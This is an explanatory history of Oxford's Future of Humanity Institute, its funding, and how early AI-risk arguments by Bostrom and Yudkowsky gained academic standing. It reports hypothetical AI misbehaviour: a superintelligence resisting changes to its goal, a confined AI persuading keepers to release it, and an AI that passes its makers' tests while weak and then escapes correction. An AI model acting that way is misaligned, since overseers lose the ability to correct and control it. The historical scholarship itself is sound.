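# The Future of Humanity Institute and the academic standing of AI risk

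## AI risk before Oxford, and what academic standing consists of

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied the long-term prospects of humankind, including how it might end. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and directed it until it closed in April 2024. Its staff wrote about several dangers, including AI risk, the possibility that artificial intelligence far more capable than people causes a global catastrophe or human extinction. In 2005 few academics had written about AI risk. The other main organization working on it was the Singularity Institute, a small American nonprofit that had developed since 2000 around the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had left school early and taught himself.

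FHI often gets the credit for making AI risk academically respectable. An Oxford affiliation, an Oxford University Press book and a refereed article all confer respectability, but different people grant each one, and in some cases nobody has checked the argument. Judging which of these mattered requires knowing what the argument was before FHI existed and what each kind of academic approval involves.

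### The argument before 2005

The oldest part of the argument for AI risk dates from 1965, when I. J. Good observed that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity (Bostrom, 2005, *A History of Transhumanist Thought*). A machine better than any person at all such activities could therefore design an even better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In 1993, Vernor Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the end of the human era shortly after.

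The version that Bostrom and Yudkowsky defended turns on what such a machine would be trying to do. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set it out in six pages of a conference volume. Without its asides it goes like this:

1. People may build a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every field, and they may do so within the lifetime of some people now alive.
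2. The last stage could be very quick, perhaps a matter of days, because the step from human-level AI to superintelligence looks much easier than the step from present machines to human level.
3. A superintelligence need not want what people want. Its only goal could be to make as many paperclips as possible, and it would resist any attempt to give it another goal, since that would mean fewer paperclips.
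4. The first superintelligence might well have no rival, and could then defeat any attempt to stop it.
5. So the goal that its designers choose at the start may settle the future of humanity, and a well-meaning team that gets the goal wrong may have no second chance.

Bostrom called the paper a "cartoonish sketch", and the support for its steps is uneven. The claim about speed rests only on a comparison of difficulty. He supported the claim that a machine confined to an isolated computer might talk its keepers into releasing it by citing a web page on which Yudkowsky described an experiment. The most careful reasoning concerns the stability of goals. An agent that judges every option by how well it serves goal X will judge "stop wanting X" by the same measure, and will normally reject it. Bostrom limited this argument to agents with a definite top goal, which he thought people may not have.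 He considered the conclusion good news, because a superintelligence that began friendly could be relied on to stay friendly. He did not want the research stopped, since a superintelligence could help against other dangers, such as weapons built with advanced nanotechnology. He concluded that the overall risk would be lowest if people built one "with great care, as soon as possible".

Two years earlier, Yudkowsky had written a report of nearly book length on the same worry, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). He wrote that the future of humanity was at stake, but devoted most of the report to the engineering problem of designing a goal system that stays benevolent while the AI improves itself. He imagined a sceptic who describes an AI that, asked to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, converts the solar system into computing hardware and exterminates humanity along the way. Yudkowsky replied that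 everyone in the audience recognises this outcome as unfriendly, and that an AI which fully understood the judgement behind that reaction might need no crude restrictions. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) describes a similar case, in which a superintelligence told to solve a mathematical problem turns the matter of the solar system into a giant calculating device and kills the person who asked. Bostrom placed it fourth in a list of ways the world could end, ranked roughly by probability, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living.

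The likeness is unsurprising, since both men belonged to the same small world of email lists. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome human biological limits, including ageing, disease and limited intelligence. Transhumanists discuss both existing techniques, such as drugs that improve memory, and ones that do not yet exist, such as copying a human mind onto a computer. One branch, the extropians, started an email list in 1991, according to *The Politics of Transhumanism*. In *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025), the journalist Tom Ough places Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Anders Sandberg, later one of FHI's first researchers, in this community, and adds that Bostrom and Yudkowsky often corresponded. Bostrom thought the quality of the postings varied ("putting it mildly"), but that the best were in some respects far ahead of anything in print.

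The two differed in their professional position. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, Bostrom took a doctorate at the London School of Economics in 2000, lectured at Yale until 2002 and held a British Academy fellowship in Oxford's philosophy faculty from 2003. In 1998 he and the philosopher David Pearce had founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly, as Bostrom later put it, to develop a more "academically respectable" transhumanism, free of the "cultishness" that some critics saw in earlier gatherings. The search for academic standing therefore began seven years before FHI was founded, among people who already held the views in question.

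### Existential and global catastrophic risk

Two terms from these years recur throughout FHI's publications on the subject. In 2002, Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens either to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of the definition covers futures where people survive but can never recover what they have lost. A superintelligence that killed everyone in pursuit of a badly chosen goal would be an existential catastrophe.

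A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm on a global scale, whether or not humanity recovers. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) set a rough threshold, which an influenza pandemic would meet if it killed 10 million people or cost 10 trillion dollars, but an earthquake that killed 10,000 people or did 10 billion dollars of damage would not. They deliberately left the cases in between vague. Existential risks are a subset of global catastrophic risks, and the Spanish flu of 1918 was a global catastrophe but nowhere near an existential one. The practical difference is that nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe afterwards. Bostrom concluded that existential risks can't be managed in the usual way, by seeing what happens and doing better next time.

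It also makes evidence harder to get. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids by counting craters. Bostrom and Cirkovic conceded that for many other risks the data and tested models do not exist, so the analyst has to rely on "plausibility arguments, analogies, and subjective judgement". They thought it a mistake to ignore such risks for that reason, since some of the largest might be among them. That is a fair point about priorities, but outside readers still have little to check, so they will rely more on signs that someone competent has already checked.

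### Who checks what

The most visible of these signs is the affiliation, the institution listed beside the author's name. It shows that the author holds a post there, or did at the time. Universities do not normally review their philosophers' papers before publication, so an affiliation does not mean that the university endorses the contents. The 2002 paper on existential risks first appeared with the address of Yale's philosophy department. The copy now on Bostrom's website is labelled "Oxford University", but this gives readers no more reason to believe what the paper says.

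An affiliation is evidence, at most, that a panel once chose the author for a job. When Sandberg came to Oxford in July 2005 for his interview, members of the philosophy faculty heard him explain some neuroscience and learned that he could design websites, and he got the post. Nothing in Ough's account suggests that they considered whether minds can run on computers, one of Sandberg's chief interests. Ignoring that question would have been normal. In *Academic appointments* (1989), the philosopher David Lewis wrote that people in a department meeting will call a candidate's work undisciplined or shallow, but nobody will argue for or against a candidate on the ground that his doctrines are true or false. Lewis relied on his own experience of two departments and hundreds of letters of reference rather than on systematic data, though few academics would find the scene unfamiliar. The custom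 puzzled him, since universities exist to advance knowledge and nobody can know what is false. He explained it as a kind of truce in which rival camps agree to ignore whether a candidate is right, because otherwise every change of majority would decide whom the department could hire. An appointment therefore certifies an author's ability and training, but not his conclusions or anything he writes afterwards.

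Refereeing judges the argument itself more directly. A journal editor sends a manuscript to one or more specialists, usually anonymous, who advise whether to publish it, return it for revision or reject it. *What Should Count for Tenure and Promotion* (2022), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, describes peer-reviewed articles and books as the "gold standard" in hiring and promotion. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, told Ough that Oxford's philosophy faculty valued "peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals that get cited a lot".

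Referees judge whether a paper is a competent contribution. They ask whether it offers something new, whether the author knows the earlier literature, and whether the conclusion follows from the premises or at least deserves an answer. They do not and could not certify that the conclusion is true, because philosophy journals regularly publish both a paper and a later reply that contradicts it, and at most one of the two is right. A referee can catch a bad inference or a missed objection, but even in an experimental science rarely repeats the experiment. For AI risk around 2002, there was no experiment to repeat. A careful referee could test whether the dangerous outcome followed from a rapid rise to superintelligence, but had no data comparable to the crater record for asteroid impacts against which to test whether the rise would be rapid.

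The weight of peer review also depends on who the referees are. Oxford's archive lists the existential risks paper as "peer reviewed", a label that doesn't distinguish between journals. The paper appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which had begun as the *Journal of Transhumanism*, a publication of the association that Bostrom had helped to found. Given that history, its reviewers may have been strict, but they were probably people already familiar with superintelligence. Their approval is therefore weaker evidence of acceptance by philosophers at large than approval from referees at a general philosophy journal would have been.

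A university press also consults outside readers, on a proposal or a full manuscript, and a committee of academics then decides whether the book can carry the university's name. The readers judge whether the author is competent and the book is worth publishing, but they seldom check a full manuscript line by line. The press must consider whether the book will sell. Oxford University Press is formally a department of the University of Oxford, but its authors need no connection with the university, and publication there does not mean that Oxford's scholars share an author's views. Milan Cirkovic, for example, who edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* with Bostrom, worked at the Astronomical Observatory of Belgrade.

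That book was a collection, and collections are vetted more loosely. The editors choose who will write on what, often before the chapter is written, and they are mainly the ones who read the drafts. An invitation therefore reflects the editors' opinion of the author. How much further checking a chapter gets varies from book to book and is hard to see from outside. Bostrom and Cirkovic thanked one person, the physicist Cosma Shalizi, for a critical reading of an entire draft. The press may have used other readers, who normally stay anonymous. A reviewer in *Nature* called the book a mine of "peer-reviewed information", and the phrase appeared on the book's website, the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). The phrase may have been accurate, but a reader could easily take it to mean that every chapter had been reviewed like a journal article, and nothing on the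 website supports that.

The Singularity Institute usually published its employees' work itself, as technical reports, so no outsider had the power to refuse it. Outsiders could still criticise it. In April 2001 Yudkowsky announced an "open commentary" version of his report on a mailing list, in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (Yudkowsky, 2001), and asked readers to consult the report's list of frequent questions before they sent him objections. Version 1.0 followed in June, with two admiring quotations at the front. Open commentary can find real mistakes and may bring in more readers than a journal's two or three referees, but nobody can make the author answer. In-house reports could also be casual in ways that an editor would probably not have allowed. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) told readers that his account of what a friendly AI should aim at would be good until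 late June, when he planned to have "an unexpected insight", and then added that it had taken two days.

Whether a work appeared as a report or a journal article was a poor guide to its author's academic standing. FHI issued technical reports, including a 2008 study of how one might emulate a human brain on a computer, which carried Oxford's name but were not refereed by a journal. Bostrom's paper on existential risks began as a talk at a meeting of the Foresight Institute, a group set up to prepare the world for nanotechnology. He posted a longer version online and asked for comments, and in the Foresight Institute's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios* he wondered whether it might become a "white paper" there. Bostrom was then a lecturer at Yale, and if the paper had become one, much the same argument would have appeared as an advocacy group's pamphlet.

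Ough writes that when Yudkowsky later published with Bostrom, the co-authorship "symbolised the entrance of his unorthodox ideas into the august halls of academia". That may be so, but academic standing has separate parts, including a co-author with an Oxford post, a publisher with outside readers and a new audience. Any of these might have changed how people received an argument that had circulated on mailing lists for years. Which of them did, and for which claims?

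## How the institute was founded and paid for inside Oxford, 2005 to 2012

FHI was part of Oxford before it had staff or publications of its own. Bostrom already had a fellowship in the Faculty of Philosophy, which ran until 2005, and Ough thinks his position there made the stroke of luck that followed possible. Julian Savulescu, another young philosopher interested in human enhancement (using medicine and technology to improve the abilities of healthy people), told Bostrom that the businessman James Martin was planning to fund research at Oxford on the future. Bostrom went to the university's development office, which deals with donors, and argued for including his own subjects.

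### James Martin's gift

Martin had studied physics at Oxford in the 1950s and made his career in computing. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Dr James Martin*, he wrote over 100 textbooks, and in *The Wired Society* (1978) he foresaw much of how computers and telecommunications would change everyday life. He thought academics had become too specialised to deal with large questions. He had already promised the university £670,000 a year for an Institute for Science and Civilisation, Times Higher Education reported. Bostrom had come across him before, and appeared in a documentary that Martin produced in 2006.

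FHI's former staff tell another story. Oxford liked to seat its donors next to exciting academics at dinner, and they say that one evening Martin sat beside Bostrom and heard about existential risk and transhumanism. One early member told Ough that Martin was "blown away". Nobody can now confirm this, because Martin died in 2013 and Bostrom no longer remembers which dinner happened when. Bostrom also insists that there was no single turning point. The approach to the development office is the safer account, though both could be true.

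In June 2005 Martin gave Oxford what was then the largest donation in its history. Ough puts it at more than £70 million. Physics Today's *Oxford tackles the future* (2005) and The Independent's *Computer pioneer gives Oxford £60m to solve the world's biggest problems* both gave the figure as £60 million at the time, so Ough's total may include money that Martin added later. The gift founded the James Martin 21st Century School, and a small part of it went to FHI.

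The School was to have an income of £3 million a year, according to *New Oxford research centre to tackle the world's greatest problems*, a launch report from CORDIS, the European Union's research information service. It would consist of a small central office and a changing set of research institutes. Nearly all the institutes received three years of funding based on project outlines with clearly defined objectives, according to the longer extract in IFTF's *Visit to the James Martin Institute*. FHI began on these terms, with enough money for a few people.

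The launch report's examples of institutes dealt with the mind, ageing and environmental change, and did not include FHI. Martin told The Independent that he wanted work on the human effects of climate change, on working practices and on inequality between countries. But he also spoke of risks that "could threaten the future of humanity itself", which is very close to Bostrom's subject and, whether or not by design, to the name of his institute.

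Sandberg (2024), who wrote the history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* as FHI closed, thought Martin's personal interest mattered as much as his money. He observed that academic funders prefer topics with prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home discipline, and FHI had none of these. Martin could ignore these criteria. He saw the twenty-first century as a "make or break century", and he spoke up for FHI whenever he visited Oxford. Some outsiders believed the institute was his. In 2007 the Lifeboat Foundation (2007), a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival, gave Martin an award for the achievements of "his Future of Humanity Institute".

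Neither Ough nor Sandberg describes a panel that assessed Bostrom's arguments about extinction, including the one about AI, though somebody at Oxford presumably read an outline from him before the money arrived. As far as their accounts show, the university agreed to let a qualified philosopher who was already there try something unusual for three years at a donor's expense.

### The School and the Faculty

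The School had money but no central building, and a press officer described it to Physics Today as "a virtual school in a way". Its institutes therefore needed host departments, and FHI's was the Faculty of Philosophy. FHI belonged to both the School and the Faculty, which provided it with different things.

The School gave FHI its first grant and a remit to look out for long-term questions that cut across the work of the other institutes, which studied specific problems such as migration or infectious disease. Ian Goldin, who directed the School from the later 2000s, wanted research to be relevant to policy. Sandberg remembered that excellent work was not enough for Goldin, and that an institute had to answer the question "so what?". That suited FHI, whose members wanted to change what people did about large risks. The School's name also appeared in job titles, and Sandberg was formally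 a James Martin Research Fellow.

The Faculty of Philosophy supplied FHI's posts. *PostDoc with Nick Bostrom at Oxford* (2009), an advertisement for a two-year research fellowship reprinted on the blog Moral Machines, lists the Faculty above FHI in its heading. The fellow would do independent research in one of FHI's areas, assist Bostrom, and help the Faculty with examining and administration. The salary was between £28,839 and £38,757, on the university's ordinary scale. The appointment panels included members of the Faculty from outside FHI, and Sandberg recalls that the panels favoured candidates whose work other academics could follow.

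Sharing offices with the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, founded in 2003, also made FHI look less strange. Both were in Littlegate House on St Ebbe's Street. Heather Bradshaw-Martin, who worked at the Centre, helped to set FHI up and filled a page of her notebook with possible names for it. Practical ethics was by then an established part of philosophy, with its own journals and jobs, and Sandberg described a "shared understanding" that FHI's more futuristic topics fell within it. Much of FHI's early work was on questions like the ethics of memory-enhancing drugs, which a philosopher could take seriously even while doubting that superintelligence was a serious subject.

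### Income to 2012 and after

Sandberg puts the School's first grant, with its extensions, at £1.3 million for the years 2006 to 2012. That is about £200,000 a year, or a fifteenth of the School's annual income at its launch.

More detailed figures appear in the comments on *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010* (Sotala, 2011), a post on the online forum LessWrong. Kaj Sotala wrote it to compare FHI with the Singularity Institute and help himself decide where to donate, and readers added figures from FHI's own reports. FHI had a budget of £203,665 for its first year, which began in November 2005, and £263,113 for its second. It estimated that the director would cost about £50,000 a year, a research fellow £45,000 and a project officer £20,000. At those rates the first budget would just about cover Bostrom, three fellows and one project officer, with nothing left for travel or conferences.

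FHI may not have had a surplus in its second year, although one reader saw that it had spent only £135,815 of that year's money and asked who got the rest. The figures seem to come from a report that FHI issued in July 2007, when the budget year still had four months to run.

By 2008 private donors had become as important to FHI's funding as the School. FHI wrote that in the year to September 2009 about half its budget came from the School and half from "a few visionary philanthropists". Donations came to about £231,000, of which one unnamed person gave £161,308. If the School gave the same amount, FHI had about £462,000 for the year, which converts to about $711,000. Being at Oxford had not yet made FHI much richer than the Singularity Institute, an American nonprofit that paid salaries to three people and took in $426,000 in 2008 and $628,000 in 2009.

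Being part of Oxford also affected FHI's accounts in less visible ways. Toby Ord, a philosopher trained in computer science, worked with FHI as an unpaid associate while an Oxford college paid him to teach. But the university and the Faculty charged FHI for the use of facilities and took a cut of many grants, as another of Sotala's readers pointed out.

The Oxford Martin School's web pages give different dates for the end of its funding. *The Future of Humanity Institute* gives 2012 as the end of the School's "direct funding", but *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) gives 2015. Sandberg's account of the grants explains most of the difference. The original grant and its extensions ended in 2012, but in 2011 FHI had won a second large grant from the School through a new programme on the impacts of future technology, which Bostrom also directed. That grant brought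 in £1.2 million between 2012 and 2014, and a private donor added £225,000. The School therefore stopped funding FHI by name in 2012 but funded much the same group through the new programme for two or three more years. The remaining difference between 2014 and 2015 may only reflect when the last money ran out.

The new programme's best-known result was Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's estimate that automation might threaten 47% of jobs, which had little to do with extinction. Sandberg calls the figure widely cited and widely misunderstood. But the money allowed FHI to grow. In April 2014 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran its administration, told the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2014) that FHI had an annual budget of about £700,000 and a staff of twelve.

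Sandberg divides FHI's income from 2005 to 2016 into 60% from the School, 20% from private donors and 20% from Amlin, a reinsurance company. From 2013, Amlin paid £900,000 for a joint study of a risk in its own industry. Insurers all rely on the same few catastrophe models, so an error in one model could hurt many insurers at once. The percentages are rough. They fit the sums Sandberg lists, which total just over £4 million, but they omit European Union money and two large research grants that FHI's staff won in 2015. Even so, Martin's School was by far the largest single source of money in FHI's first decade. Because of his gift, FHI didn't have to persuade a research council that its subject existed, but it still had to look for other money.

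### Early staff and the ENHANCE project

Besides Bostrom, FHI had only three salaried researchers in its early years. Sandberg arrived in January 2006. According to Timelines Wiki, Rebecca Roache joined the same year to work on the ethics of enhancement, and two more fellows joined in December: Rafaela Hillerbrand, who studied decisions under risk, and Nicholas Shackel, a specialist in theoretical ethics. None of these four posts was for work on AI. One of the four may have drawn a salary from elsewhere, which would explain the count of three.

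For half of the period from 2008 to 2010, FHI's only research staff were Bostrom and Sandberg, because one fellow was on leave and FHI had only just filled another post. The new fellow, Eric Mandelbaum, was a philosopher of mind chosen from more than 170 applicants. One of his papers was about Locke's answer to the question of whether someone born blind who gained sight could tell a cube from a sphere by looking. He left in 2011 for an ordinary philosophy job. The appointment was a success by academic standards, but donors who read Sotala's comparison wondered what it had done for existential risk. FHI's first hires for technical work on AI safety were Stuart Armstrong, in 2011, and Daniel Dewey, in 2012.

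FHI's first major project was ENHANCE, which ran from 2006 to 2008 with European Union funding. The University of Bristol coordinated it. The project's CORDIS entry lists four kinds of enhancement: cognition, mood, sporting performance and lifespan. For each, the participants were to document the science, assess the ethics, help policymakers and inform the public. FHI and Oxford's Uehiro Centre worked on cognition. ENHANCE answered an EU call, under a programme on science and society, for research on the ethics of enhancing human capacities. A public funder had therefore already decided that the topic was worth studying, which none had yet done for AI risk.

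One example of the institute's work is the "reversal test", which Bostrom and Ord published in 2006. Many people feel that it would be bad to raise human intelligence by technical means. If they also think it would be bad to lower it, they must believe that the present level is about the best possible, and they owe some explanation of why evolution happened to stop there. Without an explanation, Bostrom and Ord suspected a bias in favour of whatever exists. The argument needs no predictions about future machines, and a philosopher can assess it with ordinary philosophical methods.

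Other academics noticed the enhancement work in particular. Sotala counted 59 citations to the 22 journal articles that FHI highlighted for 2008 to 2010, and 39 of them were to one paper by Bostrom and Sandberg on cognitive enhancement. The next most cited paper, on how to assess risks of very low probability, had five. Citation counts for new papers mean little, and the enhancement paper had years longer to attract readers because Bostrom had put a draft online in 2006. Still, the counts suggest that FHI earned its early academic reputation mainly in bioethics.

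Sandberg admits that the group intended ENHANCE partly as a way to keep a protected space for the questions it cared about more, while still producing the "deliverables" the grant required. He also quotes a complaint from within FHI that, for lack of unrestricted money, staff had to "chase academic funding pots" and do less relevant work. By about 2010 the group had concluded that enhancement would matter less in the coming years than catastrophic risks and AI, and it began to wind down its enhancement work.

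### How FHI described itself

AI had a small place in FHI's plans from the beginning. Before the official website existed, a page on Bostrom's own site announced the "Oxford Future of Humanity Institute", which had no researchers yet but would soon advertise jobs. The page set out four programmes: one on global catastrophic risks, two on enhancement, and one in which Bostrom asked how "radical technologies such as molecular manufacturing or artificial intelligence" would influence the future. That was its only mention of AI. In 2008 AI again appeared once, next to nanotechnology, under "future technologies", and the 2009 job advertisement did not name it at all. FHI's public material gave little sign that AI was one of the risks that most concerned its members in these years, as Sandberg reports, though he adds that it was not yet a core part of their academic research.

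The mission statements avoided the subject as well. On its first website, in October 2005, FHI aimed to become "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects", and proposed to study how technology might "change human beings". By October 2007 its mission was to "pursue big picture questions for humanity". FHI now wrote of how technology would "affect the human condition", and planned to consider how people might respond. A year later the mission was to "bring excellent scholarship to bear on big picture questions for humanity", which Sandberg finds blander. It is blander, but it is also easier for a university to approve of, because any Oxford committee would think itself able to judge good scholarship. In 2005 FHI had promised to outdo everyone else at a task that few people had attempted. The programme itself had changed much less than the slogan, and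 FHI kept most of the 2007 wording in its longer descriptions.

One of those descriptions fills a page at the back of Tickell's *Record of the Workshop on Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the minutes of a one-day meeting with government officials and other policy specialists. Under the heading "Excellence", FHI told them why they should take it seriously. It offered three pieces of outside evidence:

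- The Faculty of Philosophy had received the highest grade, five-star, in the latest Research Assessment Exercise, the national review by which the British government graded university departments.
- The *Philosophical Gourmet Report*, a ranking of graduate programmes based on a survey of philosophers, had placed Oxford in its top group for applied ethics in 2006.
- An internal university review had called FHI's output "impressive" and noted the quality of its staff and their future potential.

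The Faculty's grade was the most impressive of these but had the least to do with FHI, because the latest exercise with published results dated from 2001, four years before the institute existed. The ranking was more recent, but it measured the reputation of applied ethics across Oxford, most of which FHI had no part in. Only the internal review was about FHI itself. It counted as evidence, since the reviewers could have been unimpressed, but they belonged to Oxford too, and FHI quoted only one word of their verdict. None of the three specifically concerned catastrophic risk or AI.

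The Faculty in turn used FHI's work in the national assessment of 2014, for which philosophy departments had to show that their research had affected the world outside universities. One of the cases it submitted was Bostrom's work on existential risk. The University of Oxford's *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life* lists his advice to insurers and government bodies, his many interviews, and the £900,000 from Amlin. As evidence of the research's quality, the Faculty offered "the place of publication", saying that the journals and publishers accept only work of internationally recognised quality. Two of the five publications it cited were an edited collection and a chapter in another. The submission mentions AI once, in a list of the topics of *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The Faculty also included Bostrom's seat on the advisory board of the Singularity Institute, which it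 described as bringing "rational analysis and rational strategy" to humanity's challenges, without mentioning that the institute worked on AI.

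## The 2008 book Global Catastrophic Risks and its chapter on AI

The book behind that single mention of AI came out on 3 July 2008, the same month as an FHI conference on the subject. Bostrom and Cirkovic thought of it in 2004, before the institute existed, when a hospitality scheme of the Oxford colleges brought Cirkovic to the city. Yudkowsky wrote two of the chapters, one on errors of judgement and one on AI. He had no degree and had never held a university post, but Oxford University Press published him alongside a federal judge and a Nobel laureate.

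### Where AI stood among the risks

*Global Catastrophic Risks* has 22 chapters by 25 authors. After the editors' introduction come eight chapters of background, on subjects as different as the fate of the universe, apocalyptic beliefs and insurance. The other thirteen each deal with one danger, and the editors sorted them into three groups:

- risks from nature: supervolcanoes, comets and asteroids, and radiation from space
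- risks from unintended consequences: climate change, pandemics, AI, physics experiments and social collapse
- risks from hostile acts: nuclear war, nuclear terrorism, biotechnology, nanotechnology and totalitarian government

AI belongs in the second group because Yudkowsky mainly worried about accidents, in which well-meaning people build something that does not do what they intended. He feared extinction, which is far above the editors' threshold for a global catastrophe. A chapter in the book did not establish that a danger was real. The physicist Frank Wilczek argued in the next chapter that high-energy experiments pose no credible risk, and David Frame and Myles Allen thought climate change unlikely to become a global catastrophe any time soon. The editors seem to have wanted a chapter on every danger that people seriously discussed, whatever its author concluded.

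Readers tend to judge a chapter in a collection partly by who wrote the others. The contributors to this one included Richard Posner, a judge on the US Court of Appeals; Yacov Haimes, a past president of the Society for Risk Analysis; and Wilczek, a Nobel laureate; but no academic AI researchers. A reader who couldn't assess an argument about machine minds might reasonably suppose that the editors had applied the same standard to their author on AI. They probably tried to, but they had less evidence to judge by. An editor who wants a chapter on asteroids can ask a few astronomers whom to invite, and will keep hearing the same names. Nobody could have done this for AI risk in 2006, when the subject had no journals or professors, so Bostrom and Cirkovic had to trust their own opinion of Yudkowsky, with whom Bostrom had corresponded for years. They evidently thought highly of him, since he was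 the only contributor to write two chapters alone, and the one on AI runs to 38 pages in a book whose chapters average about 25.

Martin Rees, then president of the Royal Society, wrote the foreword. Most of it concerns nuclear weapons, climate change and biotechnology. He gave AI about three sentences, in which he repeated Good's remark that a superintelligent machine could be the last invention people need ever make. He asked readers to keep their minds "open, or at least ajar" to ideas that seem close to science fiction, and admitted that he used to think such speculation irrelevant to practical policy. His recommendation was cautious, and he did not claim to have checked the argument.

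*Nature* called the book's contents peer-reviewed, but the editors mentioned no referees in their acknowledgements, so the front matter does not settle whether that was right. The comments on Yudkowsky's chapters are better documented. In June 2006 he emailed drafts of both to eight mailing lists, mostly for transhumanists and people interested in building AI, and said there was still time to correct "gross mistakes" (*Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky, 2006). In the draft of the AI chapter dated 31 August, Yudkowsky (2006) thanked thirteen people for comments. They included both editors, the economist Robin Hanson, who wrote the book's chapter on social collapse, and Bill Hibbard, whose plan for safe AI Yudkowsky attacked in the chapter. So he did get criticism, some of it from opponents, but most of these critics seem to have taken superintelligence seriously already. A machine learning specialist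 with no such interest might have asked different questions.

### Why an AI need not resemble a person

Yudkowsky began *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008) by warning that people conclude too early that they understand AI. He had found no major work on its global risks to cite. Like the editors, he conceded that the data were missing. He added that there was no well-confirmed theory that could rule out an AI disaster, whereas physicists can rule out some accidents. He thought this made AI "more worrisome, not less". It does make the risk harder to bound, but a lack of data is not in itself a reason to think a disaster likely.

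The first error he wanted to remove was anthropomorphism, the habit of expecting human qualities in things that are not human. He traced the habit to evolution. If a complex organ needs ten genes and each is present in half the population, only one individual in 1,024 will have a working organ, so natural selection has little to act on. Complex machinery can therefore evolve only if nearly everyone already has most of the parts, which is why all people share the same basic emotions. Because other people are built like us, we can predict them by imagining ourselves in their place. An AI would not be built like us, so we could not rely on this method to predict what it would do.

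People attribute human limits to nonhuman minds even when they know better. The psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil found that subjects who firmly believed God could attend to many things at once still retold stories as if he dealt with them one at a time. Another group heard the same stories with a superintelligent computer called Uncomp in God's place and made the same mistake, though less strongly. The experiment supports Yudkowsky's claim about how people picture machines, but it isn't evidence about what real machines will be like.

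Yudkowsky argued that all human minds occupy a tiny region of the range of possible minds, and that two AIs might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia. A critic could answer that engineers choose designs for human purposes rather than at random, and test them on human tasks, which might keep their machines within a much smaller region. Yudkowsky accepted part of this. He told readers to ask which particular design people could build and justifiably expect to do good, instead of making predictions about "AIs" in general.

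Yudkowsky wanted AI researchers to work as engineers do. No procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it multiplies correctly, but engineers still make chips that multiply reliably because they keep to designs they understand. He feared that researchers would instead keep combining algorithms that worked until the result became intelligent, without deeply understanding why. He complained in particular that neural networks are opaque to the people who use them. This complaint has held up better than most of the chapter, and it applies to the language models of the 2020s, which are neural networks.

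### From ability to aims

Yudkowsky used the term "Giant Cheesecake Fallacy" for the inference that a machine will do something because it could. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but that doesn't mean it will, because it might not have that goal. He applied this criticism both to optimists who expect AI to cure diseases simply because it could and to anyone who argues that AI will kill us simply because it could. His own case for danger therefore needed a separate argument about what goals an AI would have.

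Yudkowsky described AI as an optimization process, which he defined as a system that hits small targets in large search spaces and so produces coherent effects in the world. When a friend drives you through an unfamiliar city to the airport, you can't predict the turns but you can predict the destination. He argued that a powerful AI would be similar, so what matters is its target. An AI with enough power to rearrange matter would not need to be hostile to harm people. If its target does not specifically include them, it has no reason to leave them alone, since, in his best-known phrase, "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

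Some people had told Yudkowsky that a safe AI was impossible, because any clever machine could rewrite its own program and remove its makers' restrictions. He thought this was another case of the cheesecake fallacy and gave the same answer Bostrom had in 2003, using the example that he himself would refuse a pill that made him enjoy murder. But he added that an AI trying to keep its aims could still make a mistake while rewriting itself. He suggested, without developing the idea, that it might prove each change correct in advance, as chip designers do when they guide theorem-proving software through the steps of a proof.

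He then divided the ways builders could fail into two kinds. A philosophical failure is an attempt to build the wrong thing, so that even success would help nobody. He gave the example of programmers who sincerely believe in a political system and build it into their AI. He pointed out that the first communists expected their system to make people happier, a prediction that experience could refute. An AI with happiness as its aim might detect that communism was not working, but if the programmers had made communism itself the aim, its effect on happiness would be irrelevant to what the AI was built to do.

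A technical failure occurs when a program does not do what its programmers think it does. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a story about the US Army. Researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest, and it then sorted another 100 photographs perfectly. The Pentagon soon reported that it did no better than chance. The tank pictures had all been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky admitted in a note that he could not find a first-hand report and that the story might be apocryphal. A strict referee would probably have asked for a documented case, and the chapter should have used one, since the story was its central illustration and its subject was mistaken confidence.

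He applied the lesson to Hibbard, who had proposed in 2001 to train simple machines to recognise human happiness in faces, voices and gestures, and then to make happiness, as those machines recognised it, the basic motive of more powerful ones. Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence with this motive might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiling faces. While the AI is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it passes every test its makers set. It becomes dangerous only when it is strong enough to get the same result more easily in another way, and by then its makers can no longer correct it. Hibbard answered that the tank story did not apply to reinforcement learning (training by reward) in general. He had also revised his plan in 2004, so that people's expressions of agreement would correct the machine's idea of happiness. Yudkowsky recorded both points in a note.

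Richard Loosemore made a different objection in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*. He thought it incoherent to call a machine superintelligent if it mistook a tiny picture of a smile for human happiness. Yudkowsky had anticipated this objection. He wrote that the AI might know perfectly well that its makers meant something else, but it does not get to inspect its program and hand it back, because the AI is the program. That is a good answer if the makers fix the machine's motive early, while its understanding is poor, as in Hibbard's first plan. It is weaker against a design whose motives depend on what the machine later understands, which Yudkowsky thought would take hard work to create.

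### How fast an AI could improve itself

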